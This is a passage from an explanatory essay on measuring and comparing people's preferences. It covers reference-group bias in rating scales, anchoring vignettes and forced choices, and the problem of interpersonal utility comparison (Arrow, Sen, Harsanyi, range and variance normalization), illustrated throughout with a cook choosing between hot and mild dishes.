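But vocabulary is only a rough guide to how people differ. People may have no word for a difference that is hard to notice or that nobody has needed to discuss. Psychologists also disagree about which words to count. Saucier lists twelve disputed kinds, including words for social status, for values and for a person's effect on others, such as "charming". Some, like "weird", mainly indicate how far someone departs from social norms, so a listener who doesn't know the norms learns very little from them. The hypothesis is also more about character than taste. Saucier accepts general attitudes such as conservatism as possible personality traits, but not an opinion about one specific topic, and a liking for hot curry is closer to that kind of opinion.

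### Rating scales and the reference-group effect

Numerical ratings can also depend on a comparison group. Someone who rates her love of spicy food as 8 out of 10 has to decide what an 8 means, and she may do so by comparing herself with people she knows.

Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002), in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, call the resulting distortion the *reference-group effect*. A Likert scale asks how strongly people agree with a statement. The paper's example is height. A man of 5 feet 9 inches feels rather tall where the average is 5 feet 8, and a man of 5 feet 11 feels rather short where the average is 6 feet, so their self-ratings would rank the shorter man as taller.

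Heine and colleagues studied the well-known claim that North Americans are more independent and East Asians more concerned with their groups. Of 76 published comparisons of questionnaire scores, 42 went in the expected direction and 34 in the other, which is no better than chance. Yet when the researchers asked 14 academic specialists on Japan about the 23 items of a standard questionnaire, the balance of opinion supported the claim on every item. For their experiments, the researchers used the 16 items on which the specialists almost all agreed.

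They then gave the questionnaire to 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. Everyone completed it three times, once in its usual form, once comparing themselves with most Japanese, and once comparing themselves with most North Americans. They measured how much higher people scored on independence than on concern for the group. In the usual form, nationality accounted for about 3% of the variance in this measure. When people compared themselves with the other nation, it accounted for 31%, in the expected direction. When they compared themselves with their own nation, the difference between the two nationalities reversed.

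People could have produced this pattern by believing the stereotypes. To address this, Heine and colleagues combined earlier questionnaires from about 1,700 people, none of which mentioned a comparison group. Canadians of European and Asian descent, who presumably compare themselves with many of the same people, differed in the expected way, as did Japanese people who had and hadn't spent time in a Western country. Canada and Japan as a whole did not, because Canadians scored higher on both independence and concern for the group. The differences within countries were small (about 4% of the variance among the Canadians), but it is hard to see why they would be clearer than the difference between countries unless people in the two countries were using different standards.

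Most of the questions were about traits, but Heine and colleagues expect the same problem in ratings of what people value. They cite a finding that Singaporean Chinese rated "choosing own goals" as more important than Americans did. People might be rating the value against local norms. They might also care more about what they lack, as hungry people care more about food, in which case the ratings would reflect a real difference in preferences.

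Later evidence is mixed. Heine, Buchtel and Norenzayan (2008), in *What do cross-national comparisons of personality traits tell us?*, found that behavioural and demographic signs of conscientiousness matched countries' reputations but not their citizens' self-ratings. By contrast, *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* uses two large international surveys to show that people in richer countries rate their own social and economic status higher. This correlation would not exist if everyone compared themselves only with their compatriots.

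That result rules out the extreme version of the effect, but not a partial one. If people marked themselves down by half of their country's average, ratings would still rise with national wealth, only half as steeply, and the correlation could be just as strong. Heine and colleagues had predicted that some differences between cultures would survive, since people also judge themselves by introspection, and they noted that ratings of self-esteem and well-being do differ. How much a rating depends on the comparison class probably varies by question.

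### Correcting ratings with anchoring vignettes

If people use a scale differently, one remedy is to have them all rate the same thing and compare their answers. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) does this with *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of imaginary people. Respondents were asked how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, with five answers from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". They then answered the same question about five imaginary people who lacked clean drinking water. These ranged from Alison, whose neighbours were about to elect a candidate who had promised to help, to Moses, who couldn't vote and suffered in silence.

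King and colleagues then replaced each person's answer with its position among that person's own answers about the vignettes. A respondent gets 1 if she rates herself below Moses, 2 if level with him, 3 if between him and the next person up, and so on to 11 if above Alison. They tried this with 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico, where voters had recently removed the ruling party in a free election. In the raw answers, the Mexicans reported having less say in government than the Chinese did. The correction reversed the order, and 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated themselves below Moses.

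We can apply the same method to the two towns. Suppose people rate their liking for heat as 5 plus two points for every standard deviation their ideal is above the local average. The man from the first town has an ideal of 6.5, and a woman from the second has an ideal of 7.5. Each rates their own liking and that of two imaginary diners, Rosa, whose ideal is 5, and Ben, whose ideal is 8.

| | Man from the first town | Woman from the second town |
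|---|---|---|
| True ideal heat | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Rating of self | 7.5 | 6 |
| Rating of Rosa | 6 | 1 |
| Rating of Ben | 9 | 7 |
| Corrected position | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The man gives himself the higher rating, though he likes less heat. King and colleagues describe a simple correction for cases like this one, where each person stretches or shifts the scale evenly:

$$\text{corrected position} = \frac{\text{self} - \text{Rosa}}{\text{Ben} - \text{Rosa}}$$

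This sets Rosa at 0 and Ben at 1 for everybody, and correctly places the man halfway between them and the woman five-sixths of the way from Rosa to Ben. The 11-step method above uses less of the information. With only Rosa and Ben as anchors, it would record both the man and the woman as "between Rosa and Ben" and treat them as equal.

Both methods need two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that people use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the people in the vignettes. It would fail if diners were proud of their tolerance for chilli and rated themselves generously. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone understands a vignette as describing the same level of the same thing, apart from random error. It would fail if the survey said that Rosa puts two chillies in a stew and chillies were much stronger in the second town, because people there would think she had a higher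 tolerance.

Asking everyone about several imaginary people is also expensive, so King and colleagues developed a statistical model that predicts how people use the scale from characteristics such as their country. With this model, only a sample has to rate the vignettes. *Comparability of self rated health* (Salomon, Tandon and Murray, 2004) collected health ratings from 3,012 people in six countries and vignette ratings from 406 of them.

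### When people misjudge their own preferences

Vignettes can't help if people are wrong about their own tastes. Eastwick, Smith and Ledgerwood (2019), in *How do people translate their experiences into abstract attribute preferences?*, distinguish two kinds of preference for an attribute such as spiciness. A *functional* preference is how much more a person actually likes curries when they are spicier. A *summarized* preference is the person's overall opinion of spiciness, the kind people express in conversation and surveys.

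To study how people get from one to the other, the researchers invented an attribute that nobody could already have an opinion about. Online participants imagined a planet where people had varying amounts of a power called Melb. They met 24 potential partners and decided whether to date each one. Half of the dates earned them 10 points and the other half lost them 10 points, and good dates had more Melb on average than bad ones. They then rated how much they valued Melb in a partner on a scale from 1 to 9.

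People were fairly good at this when Melb was the only attribute. Their average rating was 4.48 when good dates had one unit more Melb than bad ones, and 7.85 when the difference was five units. Adding a second power, Flobe, brought these averages closer together, to 5.89 and 7.59.

In the next experiment, good and bad dates always differed by three units of Melb, but some participants met partners with more Melb overall. When partners also had Flobe, raising the average amount of Melb from 5.5 to 7.5 raised participants' ratings from 6.27 to 7.10, even though Melb predicted a good date no better than before. Ratings didn't rise this way when partners had only Melb, or in a third experiment when the researchers kept the average amounts of Melb and Flobe equal. Eastwick and colleagues conclude that people were judging Melb against Flobe and valued it more when it stood out. The difference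 between conditions wasn't established in the third experiment alone, but it was in the pooled results (p = 0.024). The effect was about a third of a standard deviation when the two averages were unequal and close to zero otherwise.

The standard of comparison here was another attribute rather than other people. Still, if the result carries over to real tastes, what people say they like will depend partly on what is common around them. Diners in a town where cooks use far more chilli than garlic might report a stronger liking for chilli than diners elsewhere report, even if chilli affects both groups' enjoyment equally. Eastwick and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why men say they value physical attractiveness more than women do, even though it affects both sexes' liking for actual partners equally. Both sexes rate women as more attractive on average, so men who date women encounter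 more attractiveness.

People can also be wrong about which attributes matter to them. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 people pairs of work emails and asked which one they would rather have an AI system help them answer. The emails varied in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the importance of the sender and whether the request was routine. Urgency came first when participants ranked the four factors afterwards, but across the 16 emails it hardly correlated with their choices, while effort correlated at 0.597.

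Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion, which is too strong. Urgency's average rank was 2.06 and effort's was 2.18, so participants ranked them almost equally. The correlations also pool everyone's choices. If some people wanted help with urgent emails and others with emails that could wait, urgency would seem not to matter even though each person was right that it mattered to them. The researchers also compared individuals' rankings with their choices and found little agreement, but those comparisons are noisy because each person made only 15 choices and ranked only four factors.

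The practical difference was modest too. A rule that weighted the factors as participants had ranked them predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights based on behaviour. The behaviour-based weights had an advantage because the researchers derived them from the choices made in the study. Still, the results suggest that asking people what matters to them can lead to worse predictions than weighting every factor equally.

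### Choosing between two concrete options

This is a good reason to let people choose instead of asking them to describe themselves. If a diner chooses between a dish at heat 5 and one at heat 7, and dishes get worse at the same rate on either side of his ideal, he will choose the hotter one exactly when his ideal is above 6. "I like it hot" means the same thing in the first town, but here the two dishes set the cut-off, so a cook from the second town will interpret his choice correctly. The diner doesn't need to know what his neighbours like or have an accurate theory of his own tastes. Likewise, people who compare answers from a language model don't have to decide how helpful an answer must be to count as "helpful".

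The options in a forced choice have to be concrete. If a menu offers "the hot curry" and "the mild curry", the diner has to guess what the restaurant means by "hot", so the choice again depends on a comparison group. Heine and colleagues recommend forced choices with concrete, objective answers for this reason, but point out that such answers are narrower than the attitudes researchers usually want to measure. King and colleagues similarly complain that concrete survey questions often give more reliable answers without capturing the broader concept any better.

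Choices are also a slow way to learn what someone could have said in a sentence. Finding which whole number from 0 to 10 is closest to a diner's ideal heat takes up to four choices, even if he never makes a mistake. If the dishes also differ in garlic, his choice doesn't show whether heat or garlic decided it. That is why Vodrahalli and colleagues needed GPT-4o to guess at people's reasons.

Choosing a dish doesn't mean that the diner likes it. Someone whose ideal heat is 3 will choose a dish at heat 9 over one at heat 10, and a cook who knew only his choice might think he liked the dish. She would have learned more if he had said "too hot for me", even if she was unsure where his threshold was. A single choice also doesn't show how much the difference matters to the diner. Someone who would happily eat either dish can make the same choice of the milder one as someone who wouldn't eat the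 hotter one at all.

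## Comparing how strongly different people want things

Even a complete record of everyone's choices doesn't show how strongly one person wants something compared with another person. Suppose the cook knows how every diner would choose between any two dishes, and between any two gambles on dishes. She fills in the table of utilities and adds them up. Fresh and hot food gets 60 × 4.5 + 40 × 0 = 270 points and fresh and mild food gets 100 × 3 = 300, so she serves the mild food.

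A second cook with the same record could give the diners who like heat scores of 9, 6, 3 and 0 instead of 4.5, 3, 1.5 and 0. His scores describe their choices just as well, including their choices between gambles. But fresh and hot now gets 540 points and fresh and mild gets 480, so the second cook serves hot food.

Let *k* be the number by which a cook multiplies the 60 diners' utilities. If the cook serves hot food instead of mild, they gain 60 × 1.5*k* = 90*k* points and the other 40 diners lose 40 × 3 = 120, so hot food has the higher total if *k* is above 4/3. This makes *k* an exchange rate between the two groups' points, and no diner's choices depend on it. Adding a constant to someone's utilities doesn't change which dish has the highest total, because it changes every dish's total by the same amount.

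Bradley–Terry scores get their unit from how consistently a person chooses, but this doesn't give a reliable exchange rate between people, because someone may choose inconsistently out of carelessness rather than because he has only a weak preference. Money is unreliable too, because a rich diner may offer more for a dish than a poor diner who wants it more. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, argue that economists who try to avoid comparing people by using money effectively assume that an extra dollar benefits everyone equally, however rich they are.

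### Robbins's objection

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could reveal how strongly one person wants something compared with another. *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (Levy and Peart, 2016) quotes an earlier passage by Stanley Jevons, who wrote that if one mind were a thousand times more susceptible to feeling than another, in the same ratio in every direction, nobody could ever discover the difference. For example, the difference would not change what a person ordered for dinner.

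According to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, most economists came to accept Robbins's view and believe that every mind is inscrutable to others. Robbins himself was less dismissive of comparisons between people than this suggests. Pivato (2010) explains in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that Robbins considered them "purely normative", with no scientific content, but accepted that they had an important role in economics. In a 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins 1997), he called the practical implications of his disagreement with another economist "very slender". Karni and Weymark (2024) quote his remark in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* that the assumption that people have equal capacity for satisfaction rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration".

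On this view, the first cook may set *k* to 1, but she should admit that she has decided to treat the diners as equally sensitive rather than discovered that they are.

### Arrow's theorem and Sen's classification

Kenneth Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn everyone's rankings into a ranking for the group. The encyclopedia entry *Sen, Amartya K. (1933–)* lists the conditions that Arrow wanted such a rule to meet:

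- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works whatever rankings people have.
- *Weak Pareto principle*: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: how the group ranks two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- *Nondictatorship*: no single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions when there are three or more options. His framework uses only rankings, so a rule can't compare one person with another or use information about how strongly people prefer an option. The Nobel Prize's *Press release* on Amartya Sen's award says that this approach avoided a difficult question but made it impossible to say anything worthwhile about inequality.

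In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) observed that economists had concentrated on two extremes, in which people's welfare is either fully comparable or not comparable at all. Sen classifies the possibilities by which changes to people's utilities should not affect the group's ranking. If utilities aren't comparable, the ranking has to stay the same when we stretch or shift each person's utilities separately. If only the units are comparable, we can still shift each person's utilities separately, but the ranking only has to stay the same if we stretch everyone's by the same factor. If the levels are comparable too, we must also shift everyone's by the same amount.

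Adding utilities requires comparable units but not comparable levels. Choosing the dish that gives the worst-off diner the most utility does require comparable levels. In the table, the worst-off diner gets 0 from the fresh, hot dish and 3 from the fresh, mild one, so this rule picks the mild dish. If we add 10 to all the utilities of the 40 diners who dislike heat, the worst-off diner gets 4.5 from the hot dish and 3 from the mild one, so the rule picks the hot dish. The mild dish's total is still 30 points higher.

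Measuring preferences by gambles isn't enough to escape Arrow's theorem. Suppose a diner who likes heat gets utilities of 4.5 and 3 from the two fresh dishes. By stretching and shifting the scale, we can turn these into 1 and 0, or 1,000 and 999, or any other two numbers with the larger one first. If utilities aren't comparable between diners and the cook may not look at any other dish, she can learn only the order of the two dishes from these numbers. She can get further by assuming that the diners' units are comparable, or by using their preferences about other dishes to set the scale.

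### What Harsanyi's theorem leaves open

A theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955 seems to show that the cook has to add utilities. Karni and Weymark give a version with these assumptions. Each person's preferences between gambles obey the axioms of expected utility, and so do the group's. If nobody prefers gamble *q* to gamble *p*, and somebody prefers *p*, then the group prefers *p*. It follows that the group's utility for any gamble is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

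$$U_{\text{group}}(p) = \sum_i w_i\,U_i(p) + c, \qquad w_i > 0$$

Roughly, the argument is that the group must be indifferent whenever every individual is, so its utility for a gamble can depend only on the individuals' utilities for that gamble. Each person's utility for a gamble is the probability-weighted average of their utilities for its outcomes, and the group's utility must be the same kind of average. A weighted sum of individual utilities preserves these averages, but a product, for example, doesn't.

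The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Doubling someone's utilities and halving their weight leaves the formula unchanged, so the weights mean nothing until we have chosen a scale for each person. Both cooks comply with the theorem, one with *k* = 1 and the other with *k* = 2. It only requires them to behave as if they had some exchange rate, and not to serve stale food, which the diners had already agreed on.

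Sen and John Weymark also questioned whether the utilities in the formula measure what people gain. A diner might be indifferent between mild food for certain and a two-thirds chance of hot food because he likes mild food two-thirds as much, or because he dislikes taking chances. Squaring all his utilities, including those for gambles, would not change how they rank the dishes and gambles, so his choices give no reason to prefer the original numbers as a measure of his well-being. Karni and Weymark respond by explicitly adopting the normative judgement that strengths measured by gambles are the ones that should count.

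### Giving everyone the same range

One obvious way to choose a scale is to set everyone's worst option to 0 and their best to 1. The mathematician John Isbell proposed this in 1959. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, gave the name "relative utilitarianism" to the rule that rescales utilities in this way and then adds them:

$$\text{rescaled utility} = \frac{\text{utility} - \text{lowest utility}}{\text{highest utility} - \text{lowest utility}}$$

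For each of the 60 people, utilities run from 0 to 4.5, and heat adds 1.5, a third of that range. For each of the 40, utilities run from −3 to 3, and heat subtracts 3, half of that range. If each change is counted as a share of the person's range, hot food gains 60 × ⅓ = 20 points and loses 40 × ½ = 20, so the result is a tie.

This rule makes *k* equal to 6/4.5, or 4/3, because it measures how much people care about heat relative to the other things they care about. People who like heat care about freshness twice as much as heat, while people who dislike heat care about the two equally. The rule therefore treats the second group's preference about heat as stronger, by just enough to make up for their smaller number.

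Karni and Weymark defend the rule with an axiom they call impartiality. It applies when only two people care which of two gambles the group chooses, and they want opposite things. If their preferences are equally strong on the 0-to-1 scale, the group should be indifferent. Combined with Harsanyi's theorem, this gives everyone the same weight, because one person's weight times their gain must equal the other's weight times an equal loss.

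The argument won't persuade anyone who doubts that the 0-to-1 scale is right, because the axiom uses that scale to decide when two preferences are equally strong. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that they are treating people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. They also concede that their reasons for measuring strength by gambles are contentious.

*Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* starts from the decisions of a social planner instead. If the planner is indifferent between two gambles that two people rank in opposite ways, we can infer how she trades one person's chance of their favourite outcome against the other's. Three axioms about these trade-offs imply relative utilitarianism. But this exchange rate reflects the planner's own values. By watching the cook plan menus, we would learn how she weighs the diners, not how much they want hot food.

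### Giving everyone the same variance

Sen objected that other rules have as good a claim to be fair, such as setting everyone's worst option to 0 and making their utilities for all the options add up to 1. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, reply that some rules do better than others at giving everyone an equal say. They mostly discuss how to weigh rival moral theories when you don't know which is right. If anything, the idea of an equal say fits people better because, as they acknowledge, you can be unfair to a person but perhaps not to a theory.

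Sen's alternative gives different weights to preferences that mirror each other. If one diner loves one of four dishes, another hates one, and each is indifferent between the other three, the rule counts the first diner's strong preference three times as much as the second's, though it is hard to see why it should.

Equal range considers only each person's best and worst options. Suppose one diner finds two dishes acceptable and two unacceptable, with utilities of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Another has a favourite, a least favourite and two in between, with utilities of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Equal range treats the two diners alike, but the first diner's utilities differ by a full point in four of the six possible pairs of dishes, and the second's in only one.

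Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate the problem with Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which outcomes range from ten billion happy lives to ten billion lives of agony. She gives the remaining 1% to a theory that sorts actions into permissible and forbidden, and forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. Equal range makes a lie as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so she should tell the truth. The same holds even if she is only one-millionth of 1% confident in the second theory.

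Their preferred rule divides each person's utilities by the standard deviation of those utilities, so that everyone's utilities have the same variance. The best and worst dishes are then 2 units apart for the diner with two acceptable dishes, and 2.83 units apart for the diner with two dishes between the best and the worst. The larger gap partly makes up for how little the second diner has at stake in the other choices.

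In the running example, the utilities of a diner with weight *w* on heat have a standard deviation of ½√(3² + *w*²) over the four dishes. This is 1.68 for the 60 diners who like heat and 2.12 for the 40 who dislike it, so their rescaled weights are +0.89 and −1.41. The average over all 100 diners is about −0.03, so mild food wins narrowly. The tie breaks this way because the 40 have two dishes in the middle of their range, while the utilities of the 60 are evenly spaced.

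| Rule | Weight on heat for each of the 60 | Weight on heat for each of the 40 | Average weight | Dish served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | – | – | – | Hot |
| Utilities as stated | +1.5 | −3 | −0.3 | Mild |
| Equal range, four dishes | +0.33 | −0.5 | 0 | Tie |
| Equal variance, four dishes | +0.89 | −1.41 | −0.03 | Mild |
| Equal range, fresh dishes only | +1 | −1 | +0.2 | Hot |

(Each rule has its own unit, so only the sign of the average is comparable between rows.)

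Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give two general arguments for equal variance. The first is geometric. A person's utilities for four dishes can be plotted as a point in four-dimensional space. Someone who is indifferent between all the dishes lies on the line where the four numbers are equal, and has no influence on the total. Anyone else's influence can be measured by their distance from that line, and the ordinary straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation. Other measures of distance lead to other rules. Using the largest difference along any one axis leads to equal range. Adding up the differences along all the axes leads to a rule based on the average distance from the median. This last rule gives the diners weights of +1 and −2 and picks mild food more clearly. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that the choice of measure may come down to mathematical taste.

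Their second argument is about how much someone can expect to gain, by their own standards, from a small increase in the weight of their vote. Only equal variance makes this gain the same for everybody. This seems a better argument, since it concerns something a diner would care about. But it assumes that nobody has any idea beforehand which options are likely to win. The diners know that a stale dish won't win, so a say over stale dishes is worth nothing to them. A rule that counts it towards an equal share isn't obviously fair.

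### Whether the menu should matter

If the cook takes the stale dishes off the menu, everyone's range depends only on heat. The average weight becomes 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 and hot food wins, even though nobody would have eaten the stale dishes. Equal variance gives the same winner. With only two options, both rules give everyone who has a preference the same weight, so the majority wins.

Adding a dish can also change the result. Suppose the cook adds a stale dish with twice the heat to the original four. The new dish is worth 3 to those who like heat, which is within their existing range, but −6 to those who don't, whose range grows from 6 to 9. Heat now takes up a third of everybody's range, and the fresh, hot dish wins. Karni and Weymark describe the same possibility in general terms, with a new option that becomes one person's favourite, and call the reversal arguably unsatisfactory. A restaurant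 owner could get the result she wants by adding dishes that nobody would order.

Unstated preferences also cause trouble. The diners say only "hot" or "mild" because the cook already knows that they want fresh food. If she rescales their stated preferences without first adding back the preference for freshness, she counts +1 for each of the 60 who want hot food and −1 for each of the 40 who want mild, and serves hot food. The preference for freshness was the only evidence that the 60 cared less about heat than the 40 did.

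Diners could also leave freshness out on purpose. If one diner who likes heat pretends not to care about freshness, heat goes from a third of his range to all of it, which is enough to break the tie under equal range. He doesn't risk a stale dinner, because the other 99 diners will prevent that. Under equal variance, three diners would have to lie this way to change the winner. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states that a rule of this kind can be immune to lying, or independent of irrelevant alternatives, only if it makes someone a dictator.

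Rescaling separately for each menu can lead to circular decisions. Suppose one diner prefers soup to curry and curry to salad, a second prefers curry to salad and salad to soup, and a third prefers salad to soup and soup to curry. When only two dishes are available, the decision is a majority vote, so the group picks soup over curry, curry over salad, and salad over soup. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that every rule that rescales for each menu separately produces such cycles. They think it's even worse that these rules can't treat a decision as more important to one person than to another. If the menu has only one hot dish and one mild one, someone who slightly prefers hot food counts as much as someone whose throat would swell up if he ate the hot dish.

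We can't tell how strongly someone prefers one option to another unless we compare that preference with something else. Dhillon and Mertens quote a passage that makes this point and concludes that comparing people by their preferences must violate Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives. They therefore weaken the condition so that the group's ranking of two options can change when people's preferences become stronger or weaker.

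Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest using one fixed scale for all decisions. They would rescale each person's utilities once, so that everyone has the same expected range or variance across all the sets of options that might come up, weighted by how likely each set is before anyone has learned anything about the world. This avoids the cycles and lets some decisions matter more to a person than others. But it would be hard to use, since the cook would need to know where each dish falls among all the options a diner might ever face. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this because they are trying to say which decision is right, not how to find it.

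So it does seem to be a defect for the answer to depend on today's menu, but not on some wider set of options. Diners describing their tastes can ignore anything the menu doesn't offer, such as saffron, but the cook has a good reason to consider stale food when she compares how strongly they feel, even if there is none in the kitchen. If she uses a wider set, she still has to decide whether it includes stale dishes with twice the heat, and how much each possibility should count.

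### Preferring one person's life to another's

Another approach uses preferences that already compare people. Greaves and Lederman describe Makena, who prefers meat, and Laurence, who prefers fish. Each might also prefer being Makena, with Makena's tastes, and eating fish to being Laurence, with Laurence's tastes, and eating meat, or the reverse. Philosophers and economists call these *extended preferences*, and Harsanyi and Arrow both used them to compare people. Extended preferences are about having someone else's preferences, which is different from wanting that person's preferences satisfied.

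In principle, extended preferences would give the cook her exchange rate. She could offer someone a gamble with a 60% chance of being a diner who likes heat and a 40% chance of being one who doesn't, in each case with that diner's palate. If this person would prefer the food hot, the exchange rate *k* is above 4/3.

The philosopher Matthew Adler has questioned whether such preferences make sense, because Makena cannot be Laurence and both of them know it. Greaves and Lederman think this difficulty can be overcome. It is good English to say that John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus, and people can have preferences about things they can't bring about, as when a sick person wishes she were well.

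A more serious problem is that different people may have different extended preferences. Harsanyi assumed that everyone would agree if they were rational and fully informed. *Fair Utilitarianism* notes that this assumption has drawn much criticism, and Greaves and Lederman argue that it is false on any ordinary understanding of "rational" and "informed". Someone who admires adventurous eaters might well set a higher *k* than someone who admires people who are easy to please. To combine these people's extended preferences, the cook would have to decide how much weight each one deserved, which is the problem she started with.

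Greaves and Lederman's main objection is that any theory of this kind faces one of three unattractive consequences. It may contradict what people prefer for their own lives, leave a huge number of comparisons between people unanswered, or make the connection between preferences and well-being implausibly holistic and ungrounded. To see how the first could happen, suppose most people would rather be Laurence eating meat than Laurence eating fish, because they think he has silly tastes. If their view counts, meat is better for Laurence even though he prefers fish. The second could happen if we instead accept only comparisons on which everybody agrees. This protects Laurence's preference, but we will often be unable to say who is better off.

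Daniel Hausman was more pessimistic in his 1995 article "The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons". He argued that if utility only represents preferences, the only way to compare people is to give everyone's utility the same range. He took this as a reason to deny that well-being consists in getting what you prefer, because he thought such comparisons gave the wrong answers about how well people's lives were going. For example, someone with modest wishes and someone in great pain may both be at the top of their own range if each has the best option open to them.

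Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that equal range isn't the only rule, since equal variance is another. They are right, but this doesn't remove Hausman's worry. If several rules fit the same preferences but disagree about the diners, we can't tell from the preferences which rule measures how much people gain. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether their own rule measures this. It might instead be a way to stop people with extremely strong preferences from dominating everyone else, or to reach an equitable agreement when there is no fact about whose preference is stronger.

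### Rough comparisons

Sen pointed out that some comparisons are obvious even if exact ones are impossible. For example, we can say that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, without knowing the precise exchange rate between his gains and their losses. Sen proposed considering a range of exchange rates and calling one option better only if it wins at every rate in the range, an approach known as *partial comparability*. This doesn't rank every pair of options, but it ranks more of them than a rule that requires everyone to agree.

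If the cook is confident that *k* is between 0.8 and 1.25, mild food is better, because hot food wins only if *k* is above 4/3. If all she can say is that *k* is between 0.5 and 2, neither of the fresh dishes is better than the other. If only 10 of the 100 diners liked heat, hot food would win only if one of their points were worth more than 18 of anyone else's, and the cook could rule that out on very little evidence.

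Pivato argues that many important decisions are like this, including whether to spend public money on disaster relief or to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague. He also gives a reason to think that people can make rough comparisons. They routinely compare themselves with their own past and future selves, whose personalities and tastes may be very different. Someone might remember being less happy before she quit a job, or save money because she expects to need it more when she is old. He therefore finds it plausible that people can also compare themselves with at least some others.

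The step from oneself to others is open to question, because nobody remembers having been someone else. But we don't usually need such memories to see that other people are suffering. Greaves and Lederman treat it as a plain fact that a child in a malarial region gains more from a mosquito net than a donor loses by giving up $5. Jevons was right that no choice could rule out the possibility that the donor feels everything a thousand times more intensely than the child. But people have similar bodies and react similarly to illness and hunger, so it would be strange to take that possibility seriously without evidence.

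These everyday judgements draw on people's health, behaviour and circumstances as well as their choices, so they are consistent with the claim that preferences alone can't provide a common unit. They are most reliable when the difference is large. The rules in the table put *k* between 1 and 2, but the cook would need to know whether it was above or below 4/3, which she is unlikely to learn by watching people eat. Until she can narrow the range, she has no basis for saying that one fresh dish is better for the diners overall, and might reasonably let them vote or serve the two on alternate days.

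## When preferences about other people's preferences are well defined

If the cook lets the diners vote, each of them needs a preference. So far they have all had one, because they cared only about their own food. Suppose two of them, Nina and Omar, have no taste of their own for hot or mild food. Nina wants whatever Omar wants, and Omar wants whatever Nina wants. Both rules are satisfied if they both want hot food, but also if they both want mild food, so the cook could understand both rules perfectly and still not know what to serve.

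Now suppose Omar is a contrarian who wants the opposite of whatever Nina wants. If they both want hot food, he switches to mild. She follows him, so he goes back to hot, and she follows him again. Whatever they want, one of them has a reason to change.

### Fixed points

Call a list of everyone's preferences a *profile*. Each person *i* has a rule $F_i$, which gives that person's preference $P_i$ once we know everyone else's preferences, $P_{-i}$. A profile is a *fixed point* if everyone's preference is the one their own rule gives:

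$$P_i = F_i(P_{-i}) \quad \text{for every person } i$$

| Nina wants | Omar wants | Both are conformists | Nina is a conformist, Omar a contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Hot | Fixed point | Omar changes |
| Hot | Mild | Both change | Nina changes |
| Mild | Hot | Both change | Nina changes |
| Mild | Mild | Fixed point | Omar changes |

The cook can work out what people want from their rules alone if there is exactly one fixed point. If there are two, she needs more information, such as what Nina and Omar ordered last week. If there are none, the answer she gets depends on when she asks.

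Allowing people to be indifferent adds a fixed point to both columns, because someone who copies or reverses an indifferent person's preference is also indifferent. The contrarian and the conformist can therefore both be indifferent, though it's hard to see how they would reach that state from the cycle.

A close parallel in game theory is the Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. The economist Haller points out that coordinating on an equilibrium in which nobody randomises can be difficult when a game has several such equilibria, and impossible when it has none.

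Preferences about other people's preferences can fail to be well defined only if they form a loop. If Omar simply likes hot food, Nina wants what Omar wants, and a third diner wants the opposite of what Nina wants, the cook can start with Omar and work along the chain. If people stand in a ring and each responds only to the next person, the outcome depends on the number of contrarians, because each one reverses the preference as it passes round the ring. Leaving indifference aside, with an even number the preference comes back unchanged, so there are two fixed points, and with an odd number it comes back reversed, so there are none.

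### Caring about someone else's utility

Most people who care about others also have some tastes of their own. Let $m_1$ be how well things go for Nina by her own tastes alone, and $m_2$ the same for Omar. These are their *own concerns*. Nina also gives Omar's utility a weight of *a*, and he gives hers a weight of *b*:

$$U_1 = m_1 + a\,U_2, \qquad U_2 = m_2 + b\,U_1$$

Each utility appears in the definition of the other, but this needn't be a vicious circle. Substituting the second equation into the first gives $U_1 = m_1 + a m_2 + ab\,U_1$, and so

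$$U_1 = \frac{m_1 + a\,m_2}{1 - ab}, \qquad U_2 = \frac{m_2 + b\,m_1}{1 - ab}$$

Suppose that *a* and *b* are both 0.5, and that Nina gets a dish worth 1 to her while Omar gets nothing. The solution is 1.33 for Nina and 0.67 for Omar. We can also find it step by step: Nina's point gives Omar half a point, his half gives her another quarter, and so on. Her total is 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + … = 1.33.

If both weights are 1.2, the formula gives −2.27 for Nina and −2.73 for Omar. These numbers satisfy both equations, but they imply that giving Nina something she likes makes both friends worse off. In the step-by-step calculation, the effect of Nina's point grows by 44% each time it goes to Omar and back, so the total increases without limit and never approaches −2.27.

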